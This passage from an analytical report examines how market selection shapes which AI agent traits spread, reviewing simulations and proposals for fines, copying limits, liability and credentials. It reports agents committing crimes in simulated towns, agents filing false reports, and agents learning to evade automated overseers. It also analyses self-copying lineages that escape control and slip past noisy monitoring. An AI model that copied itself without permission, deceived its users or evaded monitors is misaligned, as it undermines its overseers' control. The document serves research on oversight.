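The two traits explain 0.035 of the variance in fitness. The remaining 0.055 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.23. With 40 agents, coincidence would typically shift missed faults by 0.23 × 10/√40, or nearly 0.4 points a quarter. If the same agents keep their advantages all year, the shifts add up to about 1.5 points. Twice that on either side of 4.8 gives a range of roughly 2 to 8, so a result below about 2 would refute the forecast. The forecaster should write down this threshold before the year begins, so that it can't be fitted to the result.

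The prediction could also come true for the wrong reason. If selection increases missed faults without reducing false alarms, customers are choosing agents for something other than quietness. If a maker gives a random half of its new customers a quieter version of its agent and they stay no longer than the other half, the explanation is probably wrong, even if the average changes as predicted.

### Design the simulation

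A simulation can let makers copy successful rivals, agents shut down, and new combinations of traits appear, so it doesn't have to assume that last year's relationships continue.

Simulated agents should inherit the prompt and the underlying model, because both affect what an agent reports. The starting population should include several models, in case one raises few false alarms and also misses little.

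The rule that removes agents from a market can change which traits spread. Dewhurst, Arnold and Van Oort (2019), in *Selection mechanisms affect volatility in evolving markets*, simulated 100 traders who acted at random within inherited settings, such as the average size of their orders. One rule removed the ten least profitable traders. Another drew ten traders at random and kept each with a probability equal to its share of the group's profit, which removed nine on average. Only the first rule made orders smaller over time, and it produced average profits more than ten times as high as the second. For code review, the forecaster should find out when real agents close. If they usually close after two quarters with fewer than ten customers, the simulation should use that rule.

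Selection in a simulation should also be about as strong as in the market. A simulation that removes the worst half of agents every round may get the direction of change right but the speed badly wrong. Here, 25% of companies choose again each quarter. If they leave their old agents at random, the whole effect of 0.20 must come from their new choices, so the effect on each choice is 0.20/0.25 = 0.8. In a logit model, an agent one standard deviation quieter than average must then be e^0.8, or about 2.2, times as likely to be chosen as an average agent with the same number of customers.

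In the neutral control, companies switch agents just as often, but they choose agents in proportion to how many customers each one currently has, regardless of its traits. Agents close at the same rate, but at random. Makers still copy and rewrite prompts with the same model and instruction, as in the version without money that Pilgrim and colleagues ran.

The number of runs depends on how much they vary and how small a difference matters. A common approximation is:

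runs per version = 16 × (standard deviation between runs/difference to detect)²

If runs vary by 1.5 points, each version needs nine runs for about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 2 points at the usual 5% threshold, and 36 runs for a difference of 1 point. A pilot can provide an estimate of the variation. Dewhurst and colleagues kept adding runs until a key average seemed to settle, and ended with 1,000 for each rule. That was practical because their traders needed no language model.

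The simulated customers' preferences should come from outside the simulation, preferably from records of real companies' choices. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, warns that when one model both produces candidates and judges them, selection mostly reflects the model itself. If the model that writes the reviews also plays the customers, long and polite reviews might win because the model favors them. Simulated customers should also learn about a missed fault as late as real ones do, unlike the users in Kim and colleagues' marketplace, who found out at once.

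### Three simulations from 2026

Three recent simulations differ most in what new agents inherit. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) made agents bid for the right to work on a task. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) had groups of ten agents run simulated towns. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (Pasichnyk, 2026) put 16 agents on a grid where they had to find food, and in one run also let them compete for mates.

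| | What new agents inherit | How agents leave | What the design can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Rewritten prompts | Bankruptcy | Whether an economy of prompts improves at a task |
| Akkil and colleagues | No new agents appeared | Lack of energy, or a vote | How agents behave over two weeks |
| Pasichnyk, survival | No new agents | Starvation or combat | How agents respond to scarcity |
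| Pasichnyk, mating | Parents' averaged attributes | Starvation or combat | Whether agents will court and reproduce |

#### The auction economy

The auction economy has variation, inheritance and unequal success. All its agents run on the same unchanging model but have different prompts, which determine when an agent tries to act and what it does. At each step, the highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. An agent therefore earns money by leaving the task in a state that another agent will pay to continue. It also keeps any reward its action earns from the task. Agents pay rent, and those that run out of money disappear. Rewritten copies of the richest agents and corrected versions of the bankrupt ones join the economy. Each newcomer's bid is fixed just above its rivals' bids, so it gets at least one chance to act.

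On competition mathematics, the economy's accuracy with the small model Llama-3.1-8B rose from 15.9% to 57.0% in its best run. Its average across runs was 43.9%, below the 51.9% scored by a single agent free to write out whole solutions. The financial research test had only 20 questions, so the economy's final score of 60% was two questions ahead of the 50% scored by a group of debating agents.

Qi and colleagues also removed parts of the economy to see which ones mattered. On financial research, the full version averaged 52.5%, compared with 33.5% without copies of the richest agents and 26.0% without corrected versions of the bankrupt ones. Both reduced versions scored below the population's starting 45.0%, so where new agents come from clearly matters. The contribution of wealth to choosing good parents is less clear, because the rewriting model was also trying to improve the prompts.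 A control that rewrote randomly chosen agents in the same way would separate the effect of choosing parents by wealth from the effect of rewriting.

The economy is also useful for testing whether specialists can survive alongside a generalist. An agent with access to all four financial research tools multiplied briefly after it was added, then fell back to a single copy. Two kinds of specialist, each with one tool, grew to between five and eight agents. The main limitation for the code-review forecast is that rewards depended on how well the agents did the task. A version for code review would have to reward agents according to what customers notice and measure missed faults separately.

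#### The five towns

The towns belong to Emergence AI, which builds AI agents. Four towns each ran on one model, and the fifth mixed all four. After 15 days, all ten agents were alive in both the Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash towns, three were alive in the mixed town, and none were alive in the Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5-mini towns. Fortune (2026) reports that the Grok town recorded 183 crimes and died out within four days. These figures come from one representative run per town, although Akkil and colleagues say repeated runs had similar outcomes overall.

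The agents did not evolve in the biological sense, because there was no inheritance. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports that the researchers said the agents had time to "evolve" distinct personalities. A town could create a new agent if 70% of its residents voted for one, but no town created one. The mixed town's records list a proposal for an agent called Lux as implemented, but Lux never appeared.

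Deaths could still change the mix of models in the mixed town, but only among its original ten agents.

The towns can show how agents respond to their neighbours. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed town. Claude agents committed no offences in their own town and three in 8,168 actions in the mixed one. One Claude agent committed all three, after a neighbour had twice burned down its home. Akkil and colleagues attribute such differences to the surrounding population. That is plausible, but the mixed town had only three Grok agents, in three of the ten roles, so roles and luck may also have contributed.

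The instructions may have increased violence everywhere. Every agent's prompt listed punching among the ways to gain influence, though it also warned that violence was a crime.

The towns also show why a forecaster should measure more than one trait. The Claude town had no crimes, but it had 18 confirmed cases of agents begging for credits they did not need, the most of any town. That ranking depends on using totals rather than rates, because the Grok town had four such cases in at most four days, nearly the same rate per agent per day.

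#### Survival and mating on a grid

Pasichnyk named the study after a 1908 psychological law that performance is best under moderate stress. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and could gather food, move, fight, trade, rest or train. The main runs varied how much food each agent used per turn. The last column is calculated from the study's totals.

| Food used per turn | Turns played | Successful trades | Trades per 100 actions |
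|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 11 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 60 | 12 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 60 | 29 | 6.9 |
| 6 | 58 | 16 | 5.2 |
| 7 | 20 | 8 | 4.0 |

Trade peaked at moderate pressure, even after adjusting for the fact that agents under more pressure died sooner and took fewer actions. But each row is a single run. A second run at a food cost of 2 gave a similar result, with 12 trades. Three runs on an earlier version of the program, with the same food cost and number of resource sites, gave 0, 4 and 37 trades. If results can vary that much, a peak of 29 trades in one run may be luck.

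The mating experiment was also a single run. Half of the 16 agents could propose to mate, and the other half could accept or refuse. Seventeen attempts produced three offspring. There were no attacks, compared with 76 in a survival run at the same food cost. Pasichnyk concludes that competition for mates eliminates aggression and produces communication that survival pressure does not. But the mating run also had a smaller grid and lasted 40 turns instead of 60, and the program gave agents in the survival runs no way to send messages.

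Offspring inherited a mixture of their parents' attributes, such as strength and speed, with small random changes. They did not inherit strategies, because the same model made every agent's decisions. Three offspring are also far too few to show that a trait is spreading. A fair test would keep the grid, run length and available actions the same, and compare many runs in which agents choose their mates with many in which mates are assigned at random.

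### Check the simulation against new data

A simulation can reproduce a real market's statistics for the wrong reasons. Dewhurst and colleagues calculated an exponent that describes how price swings over long periods compare with those over short ones. The exponent is about 1.8 in real markets, and it was close to 1.8 in their simulated markets under every exit rule, so the match could not show which rule real markets follow. For code review, the forecaster should choose a result that differs between the main simulation and the neutral control, such as whether quiet agents gain customers.

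The data used to check the simulation must not be used to build it. Suppose the forecaster has test scores and customer numbers for 12 quarters. The forecaster uses the first eight to estimate customers' preferences and the rule for closing, then fixes every setting, starts the simulation from the real market at the end of the eighth quarter, and runs it 200 times. The table compares invented results with two simpler forecasts. Its figures show by how many points selection raised missed faults.

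| Quarter | Real market | Simulation average | Neutral control | Repeat of the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 11 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 12 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Average error | | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

The simulation beats both the neutral control and the repeated figure here, even though the repeated figure has the advantage of using each new quarter's result. If the simulation had beaten only the neutral control, the forecaster could skip it and repeat the latest figure.

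The forecaster also needs to check the spread of the 200 runs. The middle 90% of runs should contain the real result about nine times in ten. Four quarters are too few to test this, but the forecaster can compare predicted and actual growth for each of the 40 agents in each quarter. Those 160 comparisons are not independent, because one agent's gain is mostly another's loss.

Predicting the effect of an agent's closure is a harder test of the forecast. If an agent shut down in the tenth quarter, the forecaster can remove it from the simulation and predict where its customers went. A simulation that predicts average growth correctly may still fail this test if it treats all the remaining agents as equally close substitutes.

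A simulation revised in light of its test results has to be tested again on new quarters, because the old ones no longer provide an independent test. The test may also be unreliable if the language model's training data include articles about which review agents succeeded, since the model may then favour those agents when it plays a maker choosing a rival to copy. Replacing the product names with neutral labels reduces that risk, and testing on quarters after the model's training ended nearly removes it.

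## Change which traits win

A developer, buyer or regulator who dislikes a forecast outcome can try to change it. In the code-review example, where quiet agents gained customers but missed more faults, a maker could build an agent that is both quiet and thorough. A regulator could require a test before anyone copies a new prompt, customers could charge makers for missed faults, and a platform could remove the worst agents. These four measures act on variation, copying, payoffs, and entry and exit, respectively.

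| Where the measure acts | Margin where it works best | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Variation: supply a better type, or block changes | New niche, where the first agent's incidental traits spread with it | The better type costs more, or a frozen agent keeps its faults |
| Copying: limit who may copy agents, and how fast | Resource frontier, where fast copying wins | Some agents evade the limit and multiply |
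| Payoffs: fines, bonuses and liability | Saturated role, where small cost differences move many buyers | Agents improve the measured score instead of the work |
| Entry and exit: approval and removal | New niche for approval, saturated role for removal | The cost of approval keeps newcomers out |

### Supply a better agent, or stop changes

Selection can favour only agents that exist, so one remedy is to build a better agent. It can win under the existing rules if it costs no more than the one it replaces. In the arithmetic market that charged for text, a calculator would probably have let an agent be both brief and accurate, but that agent would still have spread only if its answers were at least as short as its rivals'.

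This approach suits a new niche. If hospitals have no agent for writing discharge letters, a hospital association could pay for a careful one before a careless one becomes established. If most hospitals already used an agent for this, the association would also have to persuade them to switch.

Buyers can instead try to keep a good trait by blocking changes. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) found that a language model can reproduce with variations that its copies inherit. It adds that, unlike any organism, a model can set its mutation rate to zero, after which its lineage copies itself perfectly and stops evolving. A buyer could get a similar effect by insisting that every copy match a tested version, but the copies would also keep that version's faults, including any security flaws. Even if no lineage changed, lineages would still compete, so an honest agent could lose its customers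 to a dishonest one.

### Limit copying

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose controlling replication, treating model variants as genetic material, and changing selection pressures to work against deception and loss of control. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want human control of AI reproduction to be centralised and "absolute and complete".

Researchers had made similar proposals for evolving robots. *Robot Evolution* suggests building new robots only in reproduction centres, which could limit the number made each day, test each robot before release, and halt production in an emergency. *Embodied artificial evolution* also recommends a kill switch, but warns that evolution may produce solutions the designers never considered.

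Control doesn't always have to be perfect to stop a lineage. Suppose each escaped agent tries to copy itself 20 times. If defenders stop 99% of the attempts, each agent leaves an average of 0.2 copies and the lineage soon dies out. If they stop only 90% of a stealthier variant's attempts, each agent leaves an average of two copies and the variant's numbers double each generation. Defenders must stop more than 95% of attempts for a lineage to die out, or more than 99.9% if each agent makes 1,000 attempts. Müller and colleagues are therefore right to want very strict control where agents can easily make many copies, even if "absolute" overstates what is necessary.

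A practical rule also has to distinguish between kinds of copying. Routing software can start more copies of a tested agent within seconds, and requiring human approval for each one would make the service unusable. A regulator could allow these copies without approval, require tests for altered versions, and ban agents from copying themselves to other machines.

Rana and Singh come close to this division. They object that regulators can't apply the original proposals without measurable thresholds, and suggest banning agents from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision. They would also require signed variants that the developer can revoke, shutdown tests specified in advance, and records of each agent's prompts, memories, tools and other inherited parts. These rules are more specific, but they don't settle how much an agent must change to count as a new variant.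 Revocation also works only if the computer running the agent checks the signature, and someone who has downloaded a model's weights can skip that check.

Müller and colleagues defend early action with the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible damage. They conclude that regulators must plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. But the declaration refers to "cost-effective measures", so it better supports a ban on unsupervised self-deployment, which few customers need, than central approval of every copy.

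Limits on ordinary copying matter most at a resource frontier, where they reduce the advantage of growing quickly. Who benefits depends on the form of the limit. If every maker could add at most 10% more copies a month, and all of them wanted to grow faster, their shares would stay fixed and the leader would stay ahead. If every maker could add at most 1,000 copies a month, one with 1,000 could double while one with 100,000 grew by 1%. Large makers would then have a reason to split into many small companies.

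### Charge for errors

A fine changes which traits win by making a harmful trait expensive. Pilgrim and colleagues leave to future work a market that charges for both text and errors, but their figures can illustrate how large a fine would have to be. The calculation below, which is not a result of their study, charges one unit per token and uses the average at the start and the final averages from their two markets.

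| | Accurate agent | Terse agent | Starting agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per answer | 443 | 160 | 310 |
| Wrong answers | 6% | 90% | 63% |
| Cost per answer with a fine of 337 | 463 | 463 | 522 |

If F is the fine for each error, the accurate agent is cheaper when:

443 + 0.06F < 160 + 0.90F

The fine F must then exceed 283/0.84, or about 337. If the market detects only half of all errors, the fine must double to about 674.

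The fine has to rise further if some agents' errors are harder to find than others'. For example, an accurate agent that shows its working may reveal every mistake, while a terse agent reveals only a third of its own. The fine would then have to exceed about 1,180. Selection would also favour agents whose errors are harder to detect, so the fine might need to keep rising.

A fine just above 337 might not produce accurate agents even with perfect detection. At any fine between about 233 and 556, both the accurate and the terse agent cost less than the starting agent, so a population of starting agents could shift toward either type, depending on which appeared first. Above 556, terse agents would do worse than the starting agents.

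The fine could also drive every agent out of the market. Agents in the experiment earned 100 units per answer, so at the break-even fine both types would lose about 363 units a round and go bankrupt in the third round. A bonus of 337 units for each right answer would create the same difference in profit between the types, but each would lose only about 26 units a round. Fines therefore require higher basic pay for new agents to enter, whereas bonuses put more of the cost on buyers.

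### When buyers can't see small differences

A larger fine can make up for errors that buyers miss at random. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) examines when competition would stop the spread of machines that use resources to make more of themselves. It describes a market where even very accurate monitoring eventually fails.

In the model, many firms compete and take prices as given. Each firm uses one machine, made up of hardware and software, and buys electricity from a fixed total supply. More electricity produces more output, up to a limit. The firm chooses how much electricity to use, but the software determines what the machine makes. A machine with software of type h makes new machines with its first h units of output and goods for people with the rest. Every new machine carries an exact copy of the software that made it.

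Machines must be replaced after each round of production, so the efficient type makes one replacement (h = 1) and uses the rest of its output for people. Ely and Szentes then let the code of a few machines change slightly. They call a market equilibrium stable if none of the changed machines outgrows the normal ones.

| What buyers know about a machine | Possible equilibria | Which are stable |
|---|---|---|
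| Its exact code | Efficient only | Efficient, with suitable prices |
| Nothing | Efficient, or machines make only machines | Only the one where machines make only machines |
| A noisy reading of how many machines its parent made | Efficient, or machines make only machines | Only the one where machines make only machines |

Knowing the exact code makes containment possible but doesn't guarantee it. If all machines cost the same, those that make extra copies still spread. In Ely and Szentes's stable example, the price of machines that make extra copies is zero, so firms have no reason to supply the electricity needed for the extra copies.

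With noisy readings, the most harmful machines are easy to contain and the mildest are not. Let the reading be wrong by at most a. A normal machine makes one copy, so buyers treat any reading up to 1 + a as normal. Even if they scrap every machine with a higher reading, a machine that makes h copies leaves, on average:

accepted copies = h × G(1 + a − h)

G is the probability that the error is below the value in brackets. Ely and Szentes assume that errors close to the maximum are vanishingly rare. A machine with a slightly higher h therefore gains more copies than it loses to rejection, so it spreads. They prove that, however small a is, people get no goods in the only stable equilibrium.

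For example, suppose readings can be off by up to 0.1 either way, with the probability of an error falling steadily to zero at those limits. A machine that makes 5% too many copies passes 87.5% of the time and leaves 0.92 accepted copies on average, so it dies out. One that makes 1% too many passes 99.5% of the time and leaves 1.005, so it spreads.

The theorem doesn't cover how long this takes. If buyers scrap every suspicious machine, the type with 1% too many copies doubles about every 140 generations. If the maximum error is 0.01 instead of 0.1, even the fastest-spreading type takes about 14,000 generations to double. More accurate monitoring would not make the efficient equilibrium stable, but it could delay the harm until people have replaced the whole design.

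The result also depends on how the errors are distributed. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, scrapping the suspicious machines would stop the spread of every type that made extra copies. The model also assumes that buyers judge a machine by a single reading. If they pooled readings from machines with the same code, about 70 readings would usually be enough to detect an excess of 1% in the example above. Lineage records like those Rana and Singh propose would help them do this.

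The model is closest to a saturated role because its electricity supply is fixed. Today's agents don't build hardware, but an agent that manages a budget could spend slightly more than necessary on running copies of itself. Its customers would probably notice the excess on their bill only if it were large.

### Tests and liability

Buyers can limit a trait's spread more easily if they test for it together. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 1,000 tasks, a buyer needs about 3,000 test tasks, which is a lot for one small company but only 60 each for a group of 50. The group should keep the tasks secret and replace them regularly, because makers will otherwise select prompts that work well on those specific tasks.

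Paying for measured quality can also change what agents do. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2025) simulated a labour market where language-model agents could either bid for work or train to improve their skills. Under a flat fee, an agent received its bid whatever the quality of its work. When pay depended on quality, agents trained more over time and the market produced more value. When the market published winning prices, agents undercut one another and trained less. No agent copied another, so these changes came from the agents' own decisions, not selection. The simulation also used the true quality of every job, which real buyers seldom know.

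A market that relies on agents' reports can allocate products well and still reward lying. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a simulated sale of ten headphone products, one unit of each. Shopping agents reported how much their users valued six features, and the market used those reports to allocate the products. Across repeated sales, agents gained an average of 19.44 points, compared with about zero when the products were allocated at random. But in one sale, a search through 200,000 alternative reports found a false one that would have gained an agent 33.6 points more than the truth. If developers copied the agents that got the best results, false reporting could spread.

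Liability deals with harm to people who didn't choose the agent. Suppose a sales agent earns its owner an extra $2 per pitch by exaggerating, and one pitch in ten costs a stranger $50, for an average harm of $5 per pitch. If the owner has to compensate only a fifth of the victims, exaggeration costs the owner $1 per pitch and is still profitable. It becomes unprofitable when the owner has to compensate more than 40% of them. Small makers may go bankrupt before paying a large claim. Compulsory insurance would cover the victims, but it would also make entry more expensive.

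When several agents cause harm together, it may be hard to tell which one is at fault. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests holding the whole group liable, much as the law treats a corporation. This makes compensation easier, but it can leave careless agents with an advantage inside the group. If five agents share a $10 penalty equally, one that saved $3 by skipping a check still gains $1. The tamper-proof records that the paper also recommends would let the group charge the careless agent the full $10.

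### Decide who enters and who leaves

*Virtual Agent Economies* proposes designing markets for AI agents before such markets emerge by accident. Tomašev and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, would give agents digital credentials that other agents could check. For instance, a marketplace might certify that a seller had completed its past sales. Regulators could revoke credentials and might ban transactions with unregistered agents.

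Credentials make selection favour whatever the issuer certifies. An agent could earn a certificate for completed sales by misleading customers, and a marketplace that takes a commission would have little reason to object. A certificate based on later complaints or independent tests would favour honest agents more.

Approval also protects incumbents because its cost is often fixed. If certification costs $500,000, it adds half a cent per task for a maker that sells 100 million tasks, and $5 per task for one that sells 100,000. A regulator could reduce the difference by giving small makers provisional approval for a limited number of tasks, or by charging according to sales.

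A reputation system can make entry easier by discounting old results. In the system Chiu and colleagues used, a newcomer starts with the market's average reputation, and each new job reduces the weight of earlier ones. With the settings from one of their tests and a market average of 0.6, a newcomer reaches 0.8 after one perfect job and 0.89 after three. An incumbent with a long perfect record falls from 0.95 to 0.82 after one complete failure.

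A reputation system that starts new agents at 0.6 helps honest newcomers, but it also helps cheats that return under a new name. An agent whose reputation had fallen to 0.2 could get back to 0.6 by registering again. Tomašev and colleagues propose persistent identities for valuable agents and disposable ones for temporary tasks. A market that accepts disposable identities should tie them to an owner, so that the owner's record follows each new agent.

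Tomašev and colleagues also want to limit the advantage of wealthy users. Each user would receive the same amount of a special currency, which their agents would use to bid for shared resources such as computing power. This could weaken selection for agents with rich owners where agents compete for resources. It would not favour honesty, though, and they acknowledge that more capable agents may still bid better. If every agent received the currency, owners could get more of it just by making more agents, so the proposal includes proof that each account belongs to a different person.

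Removing harmful agents requires fast decisions. *Virtual Agent Economies* proposes that automated overseers flag suspicious activity, other automated systems temporarily freeze accounts, and people review the hardest cases. False alarms could harm honest agents. If an overseer wrongly flags one transaction in 1,000, an honest agent that makes 10,000 a day will be flagged about ten times a day. Selection would then favour agents that avoid looking unusual, including dishonest ones that have learned what the overseer looks for.

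A follow-up paper, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), makes market design the first of four layers of defence. The others are the safety of individual agents, monitoring and regulation. The paper proposes separating agent markets from the open internet and having people verify agents' outputs before they affect real-world systems. Such verification is hard to reconcile with the earlier paper, which says that agents will often act too fast for real-time human oversight. Human checks are more practical for rare, serious actions, such as large payments, than for every message.

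Neither paper tests its design, although *Virtual Agent Economies* recommends small trials, for example with a university's energy grid or a city's delivery vehicles. A simulation could find some failures with fewer resources. *Diagon* (2026) describes a test market that regularly removes its poorest agent and copies its richest. It also records how often agents pay less than 95% of the agreed price. If underpaying makes agents richer, copying the richest would spread underpayment. Researchers could run the market again with a rule against copying agents that have a record of underpayment, and see whether underpayment declines or the agents find another way to cheat.

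In Chiu and colleagues' simulation, agents with the best reputations captured much more of the work when agents could take many jobs at once. Inequality on the Gini scale (0 means equal shares, 1 means one agent has everything) was 0.70 when all jobs required the same skill and 0.24 when they required 64 different skills. A platform could therefore help newcomers by keeping separate reputations for different kinds of work.

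Anyone who introduces an entry rule should measure market concentration and customer retention before and after it. Kim and colleagues propose both kinds of measure, among others, for agent markets. If the leading agents gain share while their scores on secret tests stay the same, the rule may be protecting them from competition instead of selecting better agents.
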